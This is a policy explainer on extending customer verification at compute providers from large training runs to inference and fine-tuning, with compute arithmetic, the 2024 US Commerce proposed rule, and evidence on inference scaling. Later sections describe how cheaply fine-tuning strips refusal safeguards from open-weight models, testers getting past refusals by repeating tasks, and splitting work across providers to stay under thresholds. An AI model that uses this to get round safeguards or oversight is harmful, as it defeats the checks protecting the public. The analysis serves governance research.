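# Extending Customer Verification at Compute Providers from Training Runs to Inference and Fine-Tuning

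## How customer verification came to be tied to training runs

Customer verification, or KYC ("know your customer"), means establishing who a customer is before or while selling them a service. Banks have done this for decades under laws against money laundering. Since 2021 the US government has looked at extending it to companies that rent out computing power remotely. When the idea reached AI policy in 2023, its advocates tied it mainly to training very large models, though customers also rent AI chips to modify or run existing models.

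### Training, running and counting operations

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. Developers set these numbers in stages. The first and usually longest is pretraining, in which the developer passes very large amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to change what it does, either on examples of the wanted behavior or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the better attempts. Inference is running the model to produce output, without changing its parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune or run an open-weight model, whose parameters are available for download.

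All of this work consumes compute, the processing that AI chips do, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Two approximations are enough for most policy arithmetic:

- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The 2 comes from the roughly one multiplication and one addition that each parameter performs for every token. Training uses the same forward pass, plus a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6. Both formulas count only active parameters because some models send each token through a fraction of their parameters, and the rest require almost no computation. Both leave out the computation that grows with the length of the text, so they underestimate the total for very long inputs.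 The training formula also underestimates reinforcement learning, where the model must generate attempts before it can be trained on them.

Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 150,000 times less. Inference takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is trivial for one reply but adds up to a large amount for a popular service. Inference will have used as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which in this case is 45 trillion.

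### From banks to chips

Janet Egan of Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI made the most detailed early attempt to adapt know-your-customer (KYC) rules from finance to compute providers. Their 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, starts from what US law requires of banks. A bank must run a customer identification program, assess risk, examine riskier customers more closely, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, keep monitoring the account, and report suspicious activity to the government.

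Egan and Heim's scheme, as applied to rented chips, has five main parts. The provider first establishes the customer's identity from documents such as proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It then identifies the beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over the company or hold at least 25 percent of it. It obtains a general description of what the compute is for, including details of anyone to whom the customer will sublet. It keeps records of the large orders it fills or refuses. Finally, it reports to the government any customer who matches an official high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggested several markers for such a profile: a place on the Entity List (the US register of foreign parties that need a license to receive certain exports), strong links to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, or a request for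 far more compute than current leading models need.

A customer's purpose is harder to verify than its identity. A provider can check a company against a public registry, but no equivalent registry records what customers intend to do. Egan and Heim conceded that statements of planned use are hard to verify, because cloud companies market their services as private and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. They proposed relying on what the provider already knows from the order: which chips, how many hours, and how the chips connect to one another.

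Egan and Heim also drew a lesson from banking. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring, which Congress made a crime. Someone who wants to stay under a compute threshold can likewise divide a project among accounts or providers. A single provider can look for one customer behind several accounts, but spotting the same customer at several providers requires competitors to share information. US antitrust law may restrict this sharing, so Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on it.

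### Why they set the threshold high

Egan and Heim proposed these checks only for training runs at the frontier. They suggested an initial threshold at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading systems at the time, and expected it to cover a handful of models. The burden would then fall on customers who could bear it (they cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4) and on a few well-staffed cloud companies. They wrote that smaller models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons and targeted cyberattacks, but that a threshold low enough to cover all of them would produce too much information to be useful, and that other safeguards would have to address those models.

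Providers also usually know about large orders in advance. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in one closely connected cluster, chips were scarce, and a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below the threshold and a few to be far above it. For customers in between, they proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cutting off access for anyone who reached it without having passed the checks.

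Their remaining reason was that providers already have the data needed to measure compute use. They bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into FLOP without inspecting the customer's code or data. The conversion is approximate. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of that period, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, but training software might keep it at 40 percent of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a little over nine months. A provider that assumed peak speed would record the same rental as 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Egan and Heim also noted that, with failed attempts and refinements, a developer's total use can reach two to four times that of the actual training run. Both errors raise the estimate, so a count based on bills will reach a training threshold before the training run does.

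A bill also records chip-hours but not what the chips were doing. Egan and Heim placed inference outside the scope of their paper, remarking only that oversight of deployment compute might become a policy tool later. Yet they chose to measure the total compute a customer accumulates, which would count a month of inference the same way as a month of training. Their scheme focused on training because that was what they wanted to detect, and the measurement would have needed little change to cover other uses. The argument for the high threshold, however, depends on there being few frontier developers, so it does not extend to the people who fine-tune or run models.

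### The Commerce Department's two duties

The US government first sought customer verification in response to hacking. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could obtain records. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to require US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers. IaaS providers rent out computing resources on which customers run software of their choice. The Department sought public input in September 2021 and received 21 comments, but it had produced no rule by October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. That order also told the Department to require providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could assist in cyberattacks, and to ensure that foreign resellers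 of US cloud services verify their own customers.

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, combined both orders in a single proposed rule. The rule's identification and reporting duties had different triggers, but commentary on "the cloud KYC rule" tends to treat the two duties as one.

Each provider would maintain a written customer identification program and, before opening an account for a foreign customer, would collect and verify the identity of that customer and its beneficial owners. It would collect at least a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. Providers could verify identity through documents or other methods, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years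 after the account closed or was last used. The Department had dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers because it considered this too burdensome.

This duty applied regardless of the size of the rental or the workload. The definition of an IaaS product included free trials, virtual private servers, whole rented machines, and even services such as content delivery networks. A foreign customer who rented one chip for an afternoon to run a chatbot would have gone through the same program as one who rented ten thousand to train a new model. The main exception was for US persons, a category that included anyone located in the United States. Providers would have had to check whether a customer was a US person, but would have had no further duty if the customer and all its beneficial owners were.

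The reporting duty was far narrower. The regulatory text, reproduced as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, would require a report when a transaction with a foreign person "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" with potential for malicious cyber use. The provider would have 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to report. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape the duty by avoiding the facts. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, the chips in use, and how the customer would protect the finished parameters from theft.

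The proposal left open what counted as a large model and gave no FLOP figure. The Department would publish technical conditions later, in interpretive rules. The proposal's preamble mentioned compute used in pretraining as one possible condition.

The proposal left it unclear when fine-tuning would have to be reported. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which plainly includes fine-tuning, but its size test applied to the model rather than the run. Suppose the technical condition had been a certain amount of pretraining compute, and a foreign customer had then fine-tuned an open-weight model that met it. Read literally, the rule would make even a small job reportable, because the job trains a model of the listed kind. If the rule were read to cover only the creation of such a model, the job would not be reportable. In one of the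 Department's worked examples, a project becomes reportable midway, when changes to the training procedure or new insight into the model's capabilities show that it will meet the conditions. This example clarifies how to treat a growing project but offers little guidance on a modest change to a finished model.

Inference does not raise this problem because it involves no training. The table shows what the proposal would have required for a foreign customer, assuming no exemption.

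| Foreign customer's use of rented US chips | Identity check | Report to the Department |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model that meets the technical conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining a model that falls short of them | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model that already meets them | Yes | Depends on the reading |
| Running any model, at any scale | Yes | No |

The training trigger therefore limited what providers would have to report to the government much more than it limited which customers they would have to identify. Still, a provider learns little about risk from identification alone. The mandatory data did not include the customer's intended use of the chips, which Egan and Heim had wanted to know. Providers would also have had to tell the Department each year how they detected large training runs, but not how they detected large-scale inference. An investigator who already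 suspected an account could have requested its records and learned who held it, but the government would otherwise have received no notice that a foreign customer was running a powerful model on thousands of chips.

Tying verification to training runs fits poorly with the harm the Department described. The Department worried about foreign actors training models that assist or automate cyberattacks, but a model does this only when somebody runs it. Reporting at the training stage gives months of warning if an attacker must first build the model, but no warning if the attacker can download one.

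According to AGORA's text, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from customer identification if it ran an approved program for detecting and deterring abuse. No exemption could cover the reporting duty, so an exempt provider would still have had to report every large training run, even if it verified none of its smaller foreign customers.

### What became of the orders and the rule

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order also applied the 10^26 threshold, together with a condition on the size of the computing cluster, to the reports required from cloud providers. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the 10^26 reporting threshold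 and the presidential instructions behind the proposal's training reports and reseller requirements. The revocation left in place Executive Order 13984, the basis for the proposal's requirement to identify foreign customers regardless of workload.

AGORA lists the proposed rule as not finalized, based on a copy collected in March 2025, more than a year after the proposal was published. That copy is too old to establish the rule's status in December 2026. Anyone who needs to rely on the rule can check the Department's docket, DOC-2021-0007, for a final rule or a formal withdrawal.

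US policy still focused on training after the order was no longer in force. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls, issued a policy statement on cloud companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau warned that supplying advanced chips to an IaaS provider to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, was a red flag for prohibited military or weapons uses. The statement concerned exports and created no general duty to verify customers. The Bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau departed from this position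 in its remote-access rule of November 2026.

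## How much capability and risk inference compute adds

The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would not have required reports on inference. How much this omission matters depends on what rented chips add to a model that is already trained. They have always let a model serve more people. Since OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, they have also made individual answers noticeably better, so compute that never counts toward a training threshold can provide some of the same gains as training.

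### Ways to spend compute at run time

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write more before it answers. A model that works through a problem in 20,000 tokens does about a hundred times as much computation as one that answers in 200. The extra text holds intermediate results, which the model can check and correct. Early language models gained little from this. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes the usefulness of longer reasoning to reinforcement learning. An agent, meaning a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, extends this process by running a program, reading the error message and trying something else, sometimes for days.

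A user can also run the same task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5 percent, 20 attempts give a 64 percent chance and 100 attempts give 99 percent. With p at 0.01 percent, 100 attempts give only 1 percent, and if the model cannot do the task at all, more attempts do not help. The user also needs a way to recognize a successful attempt. Software can check whether a mathematical proof is valid or an exploit works, but a person has to read and judge business plans.

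Several agents can also divide up a job, for instance by each searching a different part of a large program for security flaws. This saves time and lets the group handle more material than one agent could keep track of.

It is not obvious whether one long run beats many fresh starts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems with repeated sampling, which makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. The comparison covered four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Repeated sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts beats the best of the smaller set ten times out of eleven. Every agent system kept improving up to the largest budget, but beyond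 a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain than the last, and the agents no longer improved faster than repeated sampling.

### What happens when testers raise the budget

The most useful experiments hold the tasks fixed and vary how many tokens a model may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with the security company Irregular. They gave models released by the end of November 2025 a set of private hacking exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI's agents had a tool that condensed their earlier work so that they could continue without exceeding the amount of text a model can process at once.

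AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve an additional 8 percent or so of the tasks. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an individual could have afforded to attempt any one of these tasks.

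AISI followed this with a wider set of tests in July. It reported some of the results as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The evidence that the horizon grew is much stronger than the evidence for exactly how much, because the 14-hour estimate probably extends past anything AISI had measured. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight or more.

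Outside hacking, AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within the budget that testers normally allow. AISI argues that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak. The technical paper behind these tests, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and recorded where each performance curve flattened. If performance is still rising when a test ends, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

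AISI also found that, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time the task takes a person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and newer models may need fewer tokens, but the trend explains why tests with small token budgets first miss what agents can do on the longest tasks.

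MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, two organizations that measure AI progress, shows what budgets of that size can buy. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished one such program in 14 hours for $251 of inference, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a single unattended run on one of the largest tasks that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Opus 4.7 solved 56 percent of the benchmark, while leading models from a year earlier would have solved about 30 percent. Epoch AI could not rule out that the models remembered some of the programs from training.

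### Eleven times the money on open mathematics

Recreating existing software is an easier test than solving an open problem, because somebody has already done it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unresolved as of August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

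Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often spending more per attempt and changing the agent's configuration. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68, two and a half times as many as in the original run. The total cost was more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
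|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra resolved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. The other three took more attempts or longer ones, as the formula for repeated sampling would predict. If a problem has a one-in-three chance of being resolved on each attempt, three attempts will resolve it at least once about 70 percent of the time. More attempts did not help with most of the list. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and resolved none.

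Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions against treating the extra attempts as a benchmark score, since budgets and configurations varied. A billing error in the original run allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom charged its work at a cheaper model's rates, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. During that run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, a result they excluded from the score. The same attempts therefore produced two solutions within $300 and three within about $550. One additional solution is not enough to fit a curve, and the software also showed Astra the wrong remaining budget.

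These costs include writing the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument, so someone who wanted only the argument might have paid less.

### The case that lesser models can catch up

Goemans and colleagues use "inference gain" for the improvement a user obtains by spending more compute at run time. They consider how it affects rules based on testing a model before release. Such rules work best if the most capable models are proprietary, so that developers can restrict them, and if open-weight models remain somewhat less capable. Inference gain can narrow that gap in capability. A malicious user who cannot get help from a proprietary model could instead run a weaker open-weight model with more compute.

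Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, performed on par with OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it generate many candidate solutions and repeatedly combine them. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The Qwen result is impressive for so small a model, but neither example shows a weak model doing the hardest tasks that the best models of the time could do. o3-mini came out about half a year before the Qwen model and was itself a small model in OpenAI's range, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was already close to the frontier.

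Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considers what the same effect does to training thresholds. He first made the argument in February 2025 and expanded it that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Citing earlier work at Epoch AI, he assumes that using 10 times as much inference compute on a task improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute, until gains level off after a few tenfold increases. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The smaller model would be far below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the revoked US order, but its user would have the performance that the threshold was meant to flag.

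The result depends heavily on the exchange rate between inference and training compute. Ord's example implies that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 5.6. At the bottom of his range, four tenfold increases multiply it by 3^4, or 81, bringing the model to about 8 × 10^25, still under the US threshold. At the top of the range, the model reaches 10^28. Its performance may also level off before it can use four tenfold increases.

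Ord expects inference scaling to weaken customer verification as well. Unlike a large training run, inference can be spread over many places and the chips of many smaller providers, so watching the biggest data centers reveals less. But he also says that if good performance requires heavy spending on every task, stolen or downloaded weights are worth less to someone who wants to use them at scale, since they still have to pay for the inference. The exception is someone with a few valuable questions, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, who can afford to spend a lot on each.

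In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining could become less effective if companies found other ways to increase capability. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the training thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked US order, along with the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes any duty on inference. Ansari also called the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is fair if "determines" means "fixes completely", but the measurements show that capability still depends heavily on the model.

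### What the base model still decides

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has defended training thresholds on these grounds. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* plots benchmark scores against the number of inference tokens and finds that each additional token improves scores less, until they level off. Ord accepts much of this. He thinks thresholds remain useful because models trained with more compute also benefit from inference scaling, and he expects the most capable models to use a lot of both training and inference compute.

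AISI's simulated network attacks give some direct evidence that further training can achieve what a large token budget does not. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the "Cooling Tower" exercise with a budget of 100 million tokens. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts with budgets of up to 100 million. The Erdős results point the same way, since only Astra resolved any problems at $300 per problem. However, nobody has reported spending $220,000 on the other four models, so the results show that they were worse at $300 per problem, but not whether they would still fail with more spending.

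By late October people had solved many more of the problems, with and without Epoch's involvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. We cannot tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget without knowing what OpenAI spent on each proof. But the results do show that AI could solve some problems that Astra had failed to solve in several attempts in September.

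AISI's horizon estimates help reconcile the two positions. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes on hacking tasks, and the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, these horizons rose to about 4 hours and 14 hours. The weaker model with the larger budget therefore outperformed the best models with the smaller one, which is the catching up that Goemans and colleagues describe. But when all the models had the larger budget, the best models' lead grew from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours.

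Goemans and colleagues concede that most of the impressive demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier, but argue that as widely available models improve, more people can do something dangerous, even if the frontier stays ahead. This argument is persuasive for any harm that requires a fixed level of skill. An attacker whose target can be breached with four hours' worth of expert work gains nothing from a model that can do fourteen hours' worth. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the open-weight models such an attacker could download were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. Extra tokens can make up some of that difference.

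Measurements so far support only a limited version of the premise. In hacking, programming and formal mathematics, where an agent can check its own work, ten or twenty times the usual compute makes a good model substantially more capable. There is less evidence for other fields, and some of it is negative. AISI noted in March that METR's results suggested the pattern might not hold for all software engineering. No published test has shown whether extra compute helps with the laboratory work that a biological attack would require.

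### When inference feeds training

Inference can also have a lasting effect on a model. Ord describes how Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself. During these games, the program used extra inference compute to search through possible moves, which made it play better than it could without searching. DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved version. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, which is still professional level.

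Language model developers can do something similar by having a model produce many solutions, keeping those that pass a check, and training on them. Ord cautions that when he wrote, nobody had shown the full repeated cycle working for language models. But even in a single round, chips that spend weeks only running a model may be producing training data for a new one. Ord says the EU AI Act counts this compute as training compute, but a provider with only its own usage records would probably mistake the work for an ordinary inference service.

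### One hard task and a thousand agents

A single user with a difficult task and an operator running many agents create different risks and use very different amounts of compute.

One of AISI's 50-million-token runs would need 5 × 10^18 FLOP, assuming a model with 50 billion active parameters and 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. This is about an eighth of the compute for the small fine-tuning job in the previous section, and it would occupy one H100 for 14 hours at 10 percent of the chip's peak speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as 20 million such runs. The danger comes from the model and the task, and a provider would struggle to notice the compute. Goemans and colleagues themselves doubt that this kind of misuse would stand out from normal activity.

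Together, many copies of a model can attack many targets at once or do the work of a large staff. Goemans and colleagues add that widespread use of a few models can spread the same flaw everywhere, and that failures can cascade when many agents interact, as they might in financial markets. Testing one copy will not reveal these effects.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, on the same model:

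- 1,000 agents × 50 tokens a second = 50,000 tokens a second
- 2 × 50 billion active parameters = 10^11 FLOP per token
- 50,000 × 10^11 = 5 × 10^15 FLOP a second

At 10 percent utilization an H100 delivers about 10^14 FLOP a second, so the operator needs about 50 chips. The calculation assumes that all the agents write continuously, and it ignores the text they read, the extra computation for long inputs, and spare capacity for failures. It also assumes that the model fits in memory. If the model had 500 billion parameters in total, stored at one byte each, the parameters alone would need seven 80-gigabyte H100s, even for a single agent.

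Utilization is the least certain number. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Serving many agents together spreads the cost of each reading over more tokens. Changing only this assumption gives:

| Utilization | H100 chips for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 40% | 13 |

At 10 percent, the 10,000 chips from the previous section's 10^26 FLOP training run could afterwards run 200,000 of these agents. If each agent used a hundred times more compute, the same chips would support 2,000. More generally, Ord argues that the more a model depends on inference scaling, the fewer copies can work at once, which reduces the immediate impact of a new model.

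The thousand agents would produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day. If an hour of skilled hacking or programming takes an agent 1 to 10 million tokens, in line with AISI's estimate, they could complete 430 to 4,300 hour-long tasks a day. Over a year they would use about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, the operator would need about 630,000 agents on about 32,000 chips.

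## What fine-tuning an open-weight model costs and changes

Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes very little compute compared with the training thresholds. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes as much as the thousand agents in the previous section would use in under two and a half hours. How serious a gap this leaves in customer verification depends on what such a small job can do to a model. It can easily remove safeguards, but adding new skills is harder.

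### From an afternoon's work to a seven-figure budget

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the model. Light fine-tuning leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The most common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds two narrow tables of parameters for each large table in the model, and together they produce a correction to it. A square table with 8,192 rows and columns holds about 67 million parameters. Two added tables, each 16 columns wide, together hold 262,144, or 0.4 percent as many.

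The saving in arithmetic is much smaller than this. Light fine-tuning avoids only 2 of the usual 6 FLOP per parameter and token, the part that works out how to change the original parameters. The software still has to trace errors back through all of them to reach the added ones. For the first section's example of 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens:

- Full fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP
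- Light fine-tuning: 4 × 70 billion × 100 million = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The full and light versions of the fine-tuning each take less than a millionth of 10^26 operations. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, so the arithmetic would take about 3 hours 40 minutes for the full version and 2 hours 25 minutes for the light one. At $2 per chip-hour, a round figure for illustration, the full version costs about $58, and twenty trial runs would cost less than $1,200.

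Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, or 6.4 billion tokens in all. Each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, for a total of 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Generation is a quarter of the operations, but it takes more than half of the 4,400 chip-hours if the chips run at only 10 percent of their peak speed while generating.

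Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) considered a far bigger effort in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They studied what a well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters the company was about to publish. They assumed the attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could spend seven figures in dollars on chip time to train it further. At $2 an hour, $1 million to $10 million buys 500,000 to 5 million H100-hours. The corresponding FLOP depends on how much of that time goes to generation, so the last row of the table gives a range, from the smaller budget at 10 percent utilization to the larger at 40 percent.

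| Fine-tuning job | FLOP | H100-hours | Fraction of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 2.8 × 10^19 | 19 | 1/3,600,000 |
| Full, same model and text | 4.2 × 10^19 | 29 | 1/2,400,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, same model, 640,000 attempts | 3.6 × 10^21 | 4,400 | 1/28,000 |
| Seven-figure budget | 1.8 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^24 | 500,000 to 5 million | 1/560 to 1/14 |

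Even the largest of these jobs would stay well under the threshold in the revoked US order if a provider counted only the customer's own run.

### Why memory sets the number of chips

Eight H100s could do the arithmetic for the full fine-tuning job in an afternoon, but the job would not fit in their memory. Chips have to hold the model in their own memory to work at full speed. The model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A standard setup for full fine-tuning stores another two bytes per parameter for the gradient, which indicates how the parameter should change, and 12 more for a high-precision copy of the parameter and two running averages that smooth out the changes. At 16 bytes per parameter, the job needs 1,120 gigabytes, but eight H100s have only 640, or 80 each.

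Light fine-tuning needs the gradients, copies and averages only for the added parameters. If these come to 0.4 percent of the model, they occupy about 4.5 gigabytes. The user can also compress the original parameters to half a byte each, with some loss of precision.

| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | Memory needed | Fewest H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Light, original parameters at half a byte | 40 GB | 1 |
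| Light, original parameters at two bytes | 145 GB | 2 |
| Full | 1,120 GB | 14 |

These are minimums. The intermediate results for each batch of text also take up memory, and chips usually come in servers of eight, so the full job would probably run on 16. Software can move some of the data to the server's ordinary memory, but this slows the work.

The largest open-weight models need far more chips. The parameters of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the trade news site Forkast. Holding them in memory takes 18 H100s. Full fine-tuning in the standard setup would take at least 140, and more if Moonshot distributes the parameters in compressed form. The full version of the 70-billion-parameter job uses one and a half times as much compute as the light version but up to 14 times as many chips, so chip count separates these jobs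 much more sharply than FLOP count does.

### Removing safeguards

When developers train a model to refuse certain requests, they change its parameters, or weights, and a fine-tuner can change them again. AISI describes this training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They also noted that others had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a user may be able to download one instead of fine-tuning.

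Researchers trying to build safeguards that survive further training usually measure success by the number of fine-tuning steps it takes to restore the dangerous ability. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ordinary refusal training fails within a few steps, while one purpose-built defense withstands hundreds. Hundreds of steps are still cheap, since even a thousand steps of 100,000 tokens each would total the 100 million tokens in the example above, or about $58 of chip time on a 70-billion-parameter model. The attacker also needs the skill to do the fine-tuning, and a defense may increase the skill required more than it increases the compute.

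Ansari distinguishes protections built into the model, which fine-tuning removes, from controls that a platform applies from outside, which can survive fine-tuning. Customer verification is an outside control, so a provider that has identified a customer still knows who they are after the model loses its safeguards.

For hacking, however, the leading open models of 2026 have few safeguards to remove. AISI's tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, ran largely unimpeded, and testers got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by repeating the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 helped with both developing exploits and carrying out offensive operations, and its safeguards blocked neither. An attacker who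 wants such help has no reason to fine-tune first, so a verification duty that applied only to fine-tuning would miss them.

### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Wallace and colleagues went beyond removing refusals and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it both public and internal data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 command-line exercises. They then compared it with o3, a proprietary OpenAI model, in both fields, and with other open-weight models in biology.

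The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules, sets a "High" level for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a fine-tuned model that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too.

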